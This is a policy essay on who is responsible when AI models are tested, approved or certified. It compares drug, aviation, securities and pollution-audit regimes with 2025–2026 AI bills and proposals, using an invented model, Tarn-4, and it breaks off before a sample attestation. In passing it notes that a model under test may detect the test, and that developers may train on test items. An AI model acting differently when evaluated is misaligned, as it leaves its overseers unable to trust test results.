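The PIP case is good evidence that approval can give injured people a second company to sue, and in this case TÜV was the only one with money. TÜV's lawyer complained that PIP, which had committed the fraud, was "le grand absent" (the great absentee). Her complaint was fair, since a court had convicted PIP's founder of defrauding TÜV as well. The EU directive on medical devices required notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state took on the liability, and the AI Act has a similar rule.

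TÜV would probably have escaped liability if it had been an American federal agency, because its decision to rely on occasional announced visits looks a lot like the spot-checking in the Varig case. Whether approval leaves an injured person without compensation therefore depends partly on whether the certifier is a private company or the state.

### A safe harbour for certified AI

Legislators sometimes encourage companies to accept outside checks by offering a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some liability if it has met a stated condition. SB 813, a California bill that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have created one for AI. The state's attorney general would have authorised private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. Applying would have been voluntary for developers. Under one version of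 the bill, if a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise.

Supporters, including the non-profit Fathom, argued that a body of experts can rewrite technical standards every few months, which a legislature cannot do. Developers would also know in advance what counted as reasonable care, instead of finding out from a jury after an accident. And since certification was voluntary, companies needed some reason to apply.

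Critics objected that developers would pick their own certifier, so certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. The TRUSTe privacy seal shows this worry is reasonable. Injured people would also have had to prove a harder case, usually without knowing what had happened inside the company. The bill did not become law in 2025.

A presumption that the injured person can rebut is much weaker than the protection Medtronic got, but it would still have given AI tests considerable legal weight. Medtronic's protection rested on full reports of all its safety studies and a long review by the FDA. AI testers have a few weeks, can't establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and may be testing a model that detects the test. If a legislature let their approval decide lawsuits, it would be relying on the tests more heavily than many of the testers do.

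Lawmakers who want to shield manufacturers from liability can compensate injured people from another source. Since the late 1980s, most Americans who think a childhood vaccine injured them have had to apply first to a federal scheme, which pays successful claimants out of a tax on each dose. The state can also end up paying without such a scheme. According to Euronews' *German court says federal government liable for COVID vaccine injury claims* (3 December 2026), German judges have held the federal government liable for COVID vaccine injuries. But the government had also bought the vaccines and urged people to take them, which goes well beyond approving them.

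Congress or a state could equally provide that approval is no defence. American law already has a similar rule for some official orders, such as an FDA order to repair or recall a dangerous device, where obeying the order does not relieve the company of liability. Such a rule in an AI law would leave Tarn fully answerable for what Tarn-4 did, even if an institute had approved the model. Tarn would then have less to gain from applying for approval, so the rule would probably work better with compulsory approval than with a voluntary certificate.

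### What a reporting body is responsible for

AISI says it is "ultimately not responsible" for release decisions, which fairly describes who has the power, because AISI can't block a release. It is less clear how much this disclaimer would matter in court, since a hospital that had never dealt with AISI would not have agreed to it.

English courts seldom make a public body pay for failing to stop someone else from doing harm, unless it had taken on responsibility for protecting the victim. AISI refuses to call any model safe, which makes it harder to argue that it has taken on that responsibility. The argument might be stronger if AISI certified models. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger who was hurt when it crashed. Claims for lost property are less likely to succeed.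 In 1995 the House of Lords refused to let the owners of a ship's cargo sue the society whose surveyor had allowed the damaged ship to sail on.

An American body that only reports findings could also face claims. In a 1955 case, a ship had run aground, allegedly because a Coast Guard lighthouse had gone dark. The Supreme Court later explained that running the lighthouse was a policy decision but failing to keep the light working was not, so the government could be sued for that failure. By analogy, CAISI would be free to decide which models to test, but it might be liable if its staff carelessly published the wrong score and a hospital relied on it. The government would probably reply that the Federal Tort Claims Act also excludes claims arising from misrepresentation. It made the same argument in the Varig case, but Burger found it unnecessary to decide the point.

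Findings can also make it easier to hold a developer responsible. If AISI tells Tarn in March that a particular jailbreak works, and Tarn releases the model unchanged in April, the hospital has evidence that Tarn knew of the danger. The 20 earlier amputations were similar evidence in Levine's case. But the hospital can use the finding only if it learns of it, which is a good reason for AISI to publish it. A certificate based on the same tests would give Tarn evidence to show the jury in its defence.

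### Blame outside the courts

Voters and journalists can blame a government even when the discretionary function exception shields it from lawsuits. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that companies should release frontier models only when the government "can assure the public that they are aligned and safe". They offer the FAA as one template for such a system. If a government gave that assurance and a disaster followed, few people would accept that the developer alone was to blame.

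Officials who have approved a product may become reluctant to admit that it has a fault, because they would also be admitting that they missed it. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that. The FAA, which had certified it, said on 12 March that there was no basis for grounding it, then grounded it on 13 March. The agency said it had been waiting for evidence linking the two crashes. That may be true, but the delay is also consistent with reluctance to admit a mistake.

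Officials don't always defend what they have approved. The Environmental Protection Agency had certified Volkswagen's diesels for years, yet it publicly accused the company of cheating in 2015. Officials can expose a fault much more easily when the manufacturer lied to them than when they had the evidence and misjudged it. Fear of blame can also make them too slow to approve products, because people harmed by an approved product can complain publicly, while those who would have benefited from a delayed one seldom know it.

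The Trump administration has been inconsistent about how much responsibility it wants. Commerce Secretary Lutnick publicly approved Fable 5, so he would find it hard to distance himself if the model did serious harm. The White House denied that it had cleared GPT-5.6, which would make it easier to blame OpenAI if something went wrong.

A body that only reports also faces political blame. If criminals attacked a hospital using a jailbreak that AISI had already found, MPs would ask why the government had left the model on sale when it knew about the jailbreak. AISI could answer that it had warned the developer, published what it safely could and had no power to do more.

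## Whether a testing body needs the power to stop a release

AISI's answer might satisfy MPs, but it would do little to reassure the hospital. A testing body can tell a developer that its model is dangerous, but the developer still decides whether to sell it, and may lose customers to a rival if it waits. People who want testing bodies to approve models think someone without a commercial stake should make that decision.

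American drug law changed after a similar problem. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, describes how a drug company sold a liquid form of the strep medicine sulfanilamide in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. About a month later, after doctors reported deaths, an American Medical Association laboratory found that it contained a poison used as antifreeze. The finding was correct, but the medicine was already on sale across the country, and more than 100 people died before the FDA recovered the rest. Congress then required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

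AI developers also have reasons to hurry. Salvador cites a 2024 press report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to speed through testing to meet a launch date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that even if most companies are careful, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

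Some developers have held back voluntarily. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the proposed rules, reports that Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that such restraint makes the public depend on the discretion of a few executives, and that a government review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight.

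The evidence that a testing body needs the power to stop a release is mostly about incentives and other industries. Two groups that support this power, Third Way and the Ada Lovelace Institute, cite no developer that released a model after a government tester told it not to. But AISI doesn't tell developers whether to release their models, so developers have had few chances to defy such an instruction.

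### Four proposals

In *Check Before Launch*, an August memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants Congress to require a review of every frontier model before release. Reviewers would have to answer "Is this model safe to release?", and a developer could not release a model that failed. Sexton would let either CAISI or government-licensed private auditors decide, with access to classified intelligence. He wants blocks to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible. He concedes that a verdict of safety is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

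The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that criticised AISI's voluntary arrangement, argued in 2024 that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers". It wanted AISI and sector regulators to have the power to demand training data and access to models, and to block models or products that seemed too unsafe. The institute's *Safety first?* (2024) also argues that tests of a model reveal little about the safety of products built on it. It proposes testing products where people use them, and the institute thinks a regulator that can refuse approval could make companies produce that evidence. By July 2026 the institute was calling for a dedicated regulator that could set conditions for release and intervene after harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

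In September 2025 US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require some AI developers to take part in government testing but let them release their models however badly the models scored. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would apply to developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. They would have to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over a model's code, training data and internal parameters on request. A developer that refused could not release the model, and would be fined at least $1 million for every day it refused, even if it released nothing.

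Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which Congress has not passed, would have the department give the developer a formal report and, within 360 days, recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements to Congress. Congress would decide on approval later, after the department had gathered evidence. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to grow into an active one.

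Amodei wants the government to be able to act on test results. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed compulsory outside testing, modeled on the FAA, for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those four risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, Amodei rejected a general pause but went further than he had in June. Stanton quotes his proposal that the government should also be able to stop a company from training a model or using it internally if it presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

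These proposals differ most over what would justify stopping a model's release. Hawley and Blumenthal would stop it if the developer refused to cooperate, which officials can establish without knowing anything about AI. Amodei would require evidence of danger in a few named areas. Sexton would stop any model that reviewers were unwilling to call safe. Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan, a health regulator could block a diagnostic tool built on Tarn-4 even if AISI had no objection to the model itself.

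Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised AI legislation. A Columbia University professor told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will lead to a light-touch law instead.

### How approval regulation works

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) describes approval regulation as a combination of required experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on their results. The maker has to show that its product is safe, and the regulator can refuse the licence. The two settle what the experiments must show before the experiments begin.

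Salvador explains that an aircraft manufacturer takes a new design to the FAA, and the two work out ground and flight tests that would show it complies with federal rules. In Salvador's version for AI, a company would need permission to start a very large training run. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would propose an experiment for each. If the finished model met every requirement, the company would receive a document stating how it could release the model. Agreeing on the experiments early stops a company from picking its best results afterwards. It also stops officials from raising the standard late, which Anthropic suspected they had done with Fable 5.

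Who bears the burden of proof can decide whether a model is released. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model whose true success rate on simulated break-ins is 30 per cent or more, and allows a 5 per cent risk of a wrong conclusion. Testers try 50 tasks, chosen at random. A model with a true rate of exactly 30 per cent would complete nine or fewer about 4 per cent of the time, and 21 or more just under 5 per cent of the time. If Tarn has to prove that its model is below the limit, the model must complete no more than nine tasks. With the burden on the government, the release can go ahead unless the model completes at least 21.

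Scores from 10 to 20 are inconclusive. A model that completed 14 tasks would stay off the market under the first rule and go on sale under the second, even if nobody disputed the result. Tarn-4, which completed nine, would just pass under either rule. Its 95 per cent confidence interval reached 31 per cent because the interval allows only a 2.5 per cent risk of error at each end. With 500 tasks, the inconclusive range would shrink from 20–40 per cent to about 27–33 per cent.

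### Which of these conditions AI meets

A legislature could put the burden of proof on developers, but they might not be able to meet it. If no test can establish the upper limit of what a model can do, a regulator would have to either refuse every powerful model or accept something short of proof. If it accepted less, it might still tell the public that the model had passed.

Agreeing on experiments is harder. Salvador, who favours approval, thinks demonstrating safety may be the most troubling obstacle, because nobody can yet list everything a model must not do or design a reliable experiment for each item. Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that officials can easily define the product they are approving or estimate the chance of harms that nobody has seen. A developer could train its model on the test questions, so a regulator would probably have to agree on the requirements and the type of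 test but keep the actual tasks secret.

Approval also works best when the product stays the same. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns of a "bait-and-switch", in which a company submits one version for testing and puts another into products. Aircraft makers change their designs too, but much less often than AI companies change their models.

Some authorities already have the power to refuse a model. American officials used export controls against Fable 5, and the EU AI Office can withdraw a model after release. AISI can do neither. But a check at release comes too late for some dangers, because a thief can steal a model as soon as the company has trained it, and the company may use it internally for months before release. Salvador and Amodei would therefore also let the government stop training. Parekh describes Amodei's version as close to a licence to train.

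In 2024, supporters of approval also expected regulators to have few models to examine. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a "release gate" at which regulators could authorise a model or demand more tests and safeguards. He thought only a few companies would train frontier models, each doing so once or twice a year. But OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models between spring and September 2026.

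### Delay, money and politics

An FDA review takes six to ten months after years of trials, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model. Sexton concedes that agencies can take years to act, citing a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. But AISI's most thorough early tests took weeks, and officials could test a model while its developer was still testing it. Anthropic, at least, seems willing to accept a delay of a few weeks. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones, and has put off training its next model from November to January. However, officials may not finish their tests before a short deadline.

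Money is a more immediate obstacle. Sexton put CAISI's budget at $15 million, and ABC News later reported $10 million. Either would be far too little for systematic reviews, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would provide no new funding for the Energy Department. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that effective safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year and suggested charging the industry, as drug and financial regulators do. Salvador reported in 2024 that training a single leading model already cost more than $100 million, so governments could afford the testing if they wanted it. Hiring enough experts away from AI companies might be harder.

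A president could also use the power to block releases to punish a company or reward a friend. Sexton sees the order against Fable 5 as a warning, because it followed a call from another company to officials who had not taken part in the earlier testing. He considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable and doubts that OpenAI would have received the same treatment. But he points out that the White House already has what amounts to a veto, and declining to pass a law would not remove it. Amodei's limits on the reasons for a block would help, and so would an appeal to a court. But a new law would restrain a president only if it also limited the older powers. Otherwise, an administration that lost under the new procedure could use export controls instead.

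### Whether approval would suit the largest companies

Compulsory tests cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one. Salvador accepts that approval could be too expensive for new companies and might require subsidies. Belfield would cover only models trained with enormous amounts of computing power, so that only very rich companies have to comply. That works less well as training becomes more efficient. Salvador notes that the best model of 2021, with 280 billion parameters, did worse on a standard exam than a 2023 model with seven billion. A fixed threshold would eventually miss dangerous models, but lowering it would cover many small companies.

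David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The term usually means that an industry has come to control the agency meant to supervise it, and here the charge is that Anthropic wants rules that would help it against competitors. Dave Karpf raised a related objection to Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that commercial incentives were dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September essay, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the November proposals.

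Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to write the law. It is weaker evidence that approval is a bad idea, since the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has no model to sell, asked for similar powers two years earlier. Parts of Amodei's plan would also be inconvenient for Anthropic. He would put outside evaluators in every frontier company with roughly an employee's access, and Parekh reports that he would not let compliance protect companies from lawsuits. Still, an established company can accept considerable inconvenience if the rules keep new competitors out, so the charge of self-interest would be hard to dismiss if large developers helped to write the tests. Industry can also influence a body that only reports. AISI needs companies' goodwill to see their models before release, and CAISI, as Hatheway notes, calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

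### Blocking a model without approving the others

Officials could have the power to block a model on evidence of danger without having to say anything favourable about the models they don't block. Much of the argument assumes instead that a body must either leave developers alone or vouch for what they sell.

American securities law lets a regulator stop a sale without certifying what is sold. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement describing its business and finances. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can issue a stop order if the statement is misleading. Under the US Code's *Unlawful representations* (2020), the absence of a stop order does not mean that the SEC has found the statement accurate or approved the shares, and telling buyers otherwise is illegal. A parallel provision on trading, the US Code's *Unlawful representations*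 (2002), covers any "action or failure to act" by the SEC. Prospectuses carry a notice that the SEC has not approved the shares.

Salvador would say this distinction matters little. He argues that a regulator that can recall a product in effect controls its release too, which makes it an approval regulator "in all but name". He is right about the developer, which won't release a model it expects to be recalled. But officials tell the public different things when they block a model and when they approve it. One bad result may support the claim that Tarn-4 is dangerous, which officials have to defend if they block it. If they approve it, they have to defend the claim that it is safe, and no number of good results can prove that.

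The distinction won't satisfy everyone who wants approval. Sexton criticises Congress's FRONTIER Act, which would allow emergency orders against dangerous models, because it wouldn't require anyone to decide, before each release, whether to block the model. If the government has to prove danger, the model that completed 14 break-ins goes on sale. People who fear a catastrophe want officials to hold back such doubtful models. But a power to block releases would cost money, take time and tempt politicians to use it.

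If a testing body can block releases, its decision not to block a model gives buyers some evidence that the model is safe, even if a legal notice disclaims any endorsement. Suppose ten models in every 100 are dangerous, and reviewers block five of them and no safe ones. About 5 per cent of the remaining 95 are dangerous, so a buyer can reasonably feel safer than before the review. If the reviewers block nine of the ten, the figure falls to about 1 per cent. To judge how much safer an unblocked model is, the buyer would need to know how many dangerous models the reviewers miss, and nobody knows that for frontier AI.

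### Sixty days without an objection

Suppose a law gives an institute 60 days to review Tarn-4, and the period ends without an objection. Tarn then announces, accurately, that the government reviewed its model for two months and raised no objection. Whether the state has approved the model depends first on the legal effect of the institute's silence.

Under the US drug law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't act within 60 days, which the FDA's own history calls "automatic de facto approval". A drug could therefore be approved because an official was too busy to review it. Margaret Hamburg, the FDA's commissioner in 2012, listed automatic approval among the law's serious shortcomings. Officials could ask for more data, and Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used such requests to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. In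 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. The US Supreme Court (1973) explained that a drug now needed the FDA's affirmative approval, which an appeals court in *Bentex Pharmaceuticals Inc v Richardson* called "a positive act".

Under a law modelled on the securities rule, the state would have permitted the release without approving the model. Tarn could probably still report that the institute had not objected, but it could not tell a hospital that this meant the model was safe. The comparison is imperfect because the SEC checks whether a company has told investors the truth, not whether its shares are a good buy. An AI institute would be looking for danger in the model itself, so customers would have more reason to read its lack of objection as a favourable opinion.

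They also couldn't tell why the institute was silent. It might have finished its tests and found little, or it might have run out of time with half of them undone. A better law would make it publish a finding on the last day:

> "We completed 31 of 50 planned tests of the 1 March version of Tarn-4, all on cyberattacks. We found no grounds to block it. We have not approved it, and we did not assess other risks."

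If 31 tests were too few, the institute would need the power to extend the review, as Kelsey in effect did. The law could also require Tarn to print the whole statement wherever it mentioned the review. Some customers would still mistake the statement for an approval, as many Americans misunderstand what the FDA's approval means. And if a criminal later used Tarn-4 to shut down a hospital, the institute could no longer say, as AISI can, that it had no power to stop the release.

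## Independent audits and certificates of limited scope

The statement that the invented institute would publish on day 60 falls between a bare test result and a certificate of safety. In 2026 American legislators and companies proposed several other intermediate arrangements, most of which give the work to private organisations. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes policymakers increasingly turning to a new class of professionals who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them.

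### Checking a company against its own promises

In early July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the delay gives companies time to prepare. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must hire an independent third party to audit it each year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

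The Illinois auditor reports on whether a developer has met its duties, which include writing and carrying out a safety framework, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If Tarn's framework requires 50 simulated break-ins and Tarn ran them, the auditor can accurately report that Tarn complied, even if the break-ins were badly chosen. The audit is still useful, because a company that ignored its published plan would have to hide that from an outside auditor every year.

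California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also requires large developers to publish frameworks but does not require audits. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defend this as a first step. They argue that regulating early may entrench bad policy, while regulating late may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them responsible for supporting their claims with disclosed evidence, and it gives public bodies ways to verify those claims.

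Singer and colleagues think California must now strengthen its evaluation and assessment system, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also want officials to decide early how detailed the frameworks must be and which companies they cover. Those choices will affect later audits, because an auditor can't conclude that a company broke a vague promise.

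On 9 September California passed a revised SB 813, without the presumption of reasonable care that would have protected developers of certified models. Under the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The agency must state on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI model. From 2029, a companion law described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) will ban unregistered people from selling audits of compliance with state AI law. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects more required audits to follow.

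### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would go further than any of the states. It would require large developers, meaning those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, to have an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The auditor and the company could have no financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

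The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, or IVO. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license these organisations after reviewing their methods, staff and independence from the AI industry. An IVO would have to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough and whether the company follows them. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and the developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

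The bill treats precautions as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That risk covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Suppose an IVO values Tarn-4's benefits at $20 billion and fears a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of that catastrophe is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $10 billion and Tarn's precautions are acceptable, but at 3 per cent the expected loss is $30 billion and they aren't. No existing test can distinguish those two probabilities, so the IVO's opinion would depend heavily on its own judgement.

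A favourable opinion would have no fixed expiry date. Once an IVO decided that new information had invalidated an earlier finding, it would have seven days to send the government and the developer a supplementary report. But the bill requires developers to publish only the regular reports, so the public could go on relying on a favourable one for months after the IVO had decided that its findings no longer held.

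If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. No court could review a provisional order before a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds.

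These rules answer some of the complaints about Fable 5. Under the bill, officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order. They could no longer use export controls for that purpose, but could still use them for another stated purpose, such as keeping technology from foreigners. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the public might never have seen the reasons for them under this bill either.

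The bill gives IVOs a strong liability shield but gives developers none. Someone hurt in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The French women who won compensation from TÜV Rheinland for careless checks would have lost under such a rule. The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless the IVO had warned the developer and recommended an adequate remedy. The threat of revocation is a good reason for an IVO to be strict, but revocation wouldn't compensate the people who were hurt.

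None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that, as of September, the bill was still with the House committees that received it in July. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. If a later Congress adopted the bill, it would also displace much state law. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act as the bill's targets, so the Illinois audits might never begin.

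### How much an auditor can rule out

The conclusions any of these auditors could honestly reach depend on what the company lets them see. Brundage and colleagues designed their four assurance levels to make that dependence visible. Auditors would get more access at each higher level. This access includes a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power among projects, records of safety decisions and interviews with staff.

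At level one, an auditor could report that Tarn-4 completed nine of 50 break-ins, but would have to take Tarn's word that the model tested was the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as a baseline for all frontier AI.

At level two, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company. The auditor might read Tarn's internal test records and discover that Tarn's own engineers had broken into the same model 25 times. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs, who could ask for unredacted records and speak to staff, would probably work at about level two.

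Auditors at level three would assume still less and examine all the relevant systems, procedures and risks. They might compare Tarn's account of its projects with how it had used its computers, to check whether it was running a more dangerous model only in-house. Only level four would give enough access and independent checking to rule out serious deception by the company. Neither level was feasible in January 2026, so Brundage and colleagues want companies to pilot both. They suggest auditors could inspect secrets on the company's premises or use AI to summarise records too sensitive to hand over.

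### A standards body that the industry pays for

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed that a single organisation test AI models, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under the Securities and Exchange Commission's oversight. AI companies would probably provide most of the new body's money, because good researchers and large-scale tests are expensive.

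Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first voluntarily share a model with the testing body up to 30 days before release. The body would develop its tests in consultation with them, update the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that companies couldn't train for them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its maker could sell it in the United States, which would turn the review into something close to a licence. The plan would define frontier models by their benchmark scores and exempt the rest, including most models from start-ups and universities.

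Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's gradual approach with Dario Amodei's proposal for a federal agency that could block models from its first day. The gradual approach fits the state of the science better, since no model would have to pass until the tests worked. But Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that they worked. If the body's funders had a large say, they could put off compulsory testing indefinitely. The Trump administration seems interested. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a July Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA.

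| Arrangement | What someone asserts | Who asserts it | Who pays | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer has complied with its duties | Outside auditor | Developer | Next annual audit |
| California SB 53 | The company's own account of its precautions | Developer | Developer | When the developer updates it |
| California SB 813 | Whatever a voluntary audit concludes | Auditor designated by the state | Audited company | No set date |
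| FRONTIER Act audit | The developer has followed its framework | Outside auditor | Developer | Next annual audit |
| FRONTIER Act verification | Precautions are adequate, given the benefits | Licensed IVO | Developer, under rules still to come | Next report, within six months, or earlier if facts change |
| Hassabis's plan | Review results, later a pass | Standards body | Mostly the industry | No set date |
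| Brundage and colleagues | The company's claims hold, to a stated level of assurance | Private auditor | Usually the audited company, for now | When a key assumption fails |

### Factories that chose their own auditors

Most of these schemes let the developer choose its auditor. The best evidence on how that can go wrong comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator.

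The economists randomly chose 240 of 473 factories to stay under the old rules. For the other 233, they made several changes together. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but the economists' own measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. Since auditors cleared 93 per cent of factories and only 41 per cent complied, a factory with a clean report had at most a 44 per cent chance of complying, hardly better than a factory picked at random. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

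Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest people taking the job. The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut most.

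Because the changes came as a package, we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. AI auditors may also have more to lose from a scandal than small firms measuring smoke in Gujarat. But they would have a similar incentive to please their clients, and in one way a stronger one, because so few companies would be large enough to need an IVO that losing one client could ruin an auditor. California and the FRONTIER Act both ban fees that depend on the result, but a company could still hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

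Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that has supervised American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. A levy on developers could fund a central pool, as in Gujarat, and a government institute could assign the auditors. Hassabis's single body would also prevent shopping, but its funders might still pressure it collectively.

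Repeat measurements would be harder to adopt for AI audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Auditors are easier to keep honest when their claims are narrow, because a second team can rerun 50 break-ins and compare scores. It can't check an opinion that benefits outweigh risks in the same way, because if the two teams disagree, neither has the equivalent of a pollution reading to show who is right.

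### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

A government agency that makes the final decision can still depend on the company for evidence. The FAA authorises some manufacturers' employees to do certification work on its behalf, partly because they know the aircraft best. Boeing had about 1,500 employees in this programme, according to the House transport committee's 2020 final report on the 737 MAX. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

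The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off in both crashes, which killed 346 people. According to the committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who answered reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they complained about it.

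Delegating certification work to Boeing was only one cause of the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. The FAA had also delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the people who do the delegated work and banned managers from interfering with them.

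An AI agency modelled on the FAA but with CAISI's budget would have to delegate far more than the FAA does, and the people best able to get a model to show its abilities often work for the company that trained it. An IVO's staff would at least not be employed by the developer, though they would still need the developer's engineers to explain the systems they were examining.

### A sample attestation

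A limited certificate could avoid many of these problems if it covered one result, said how the auditor got it, and had an end date. Suppose an invented firm called Larkfield tested Tarn-4:

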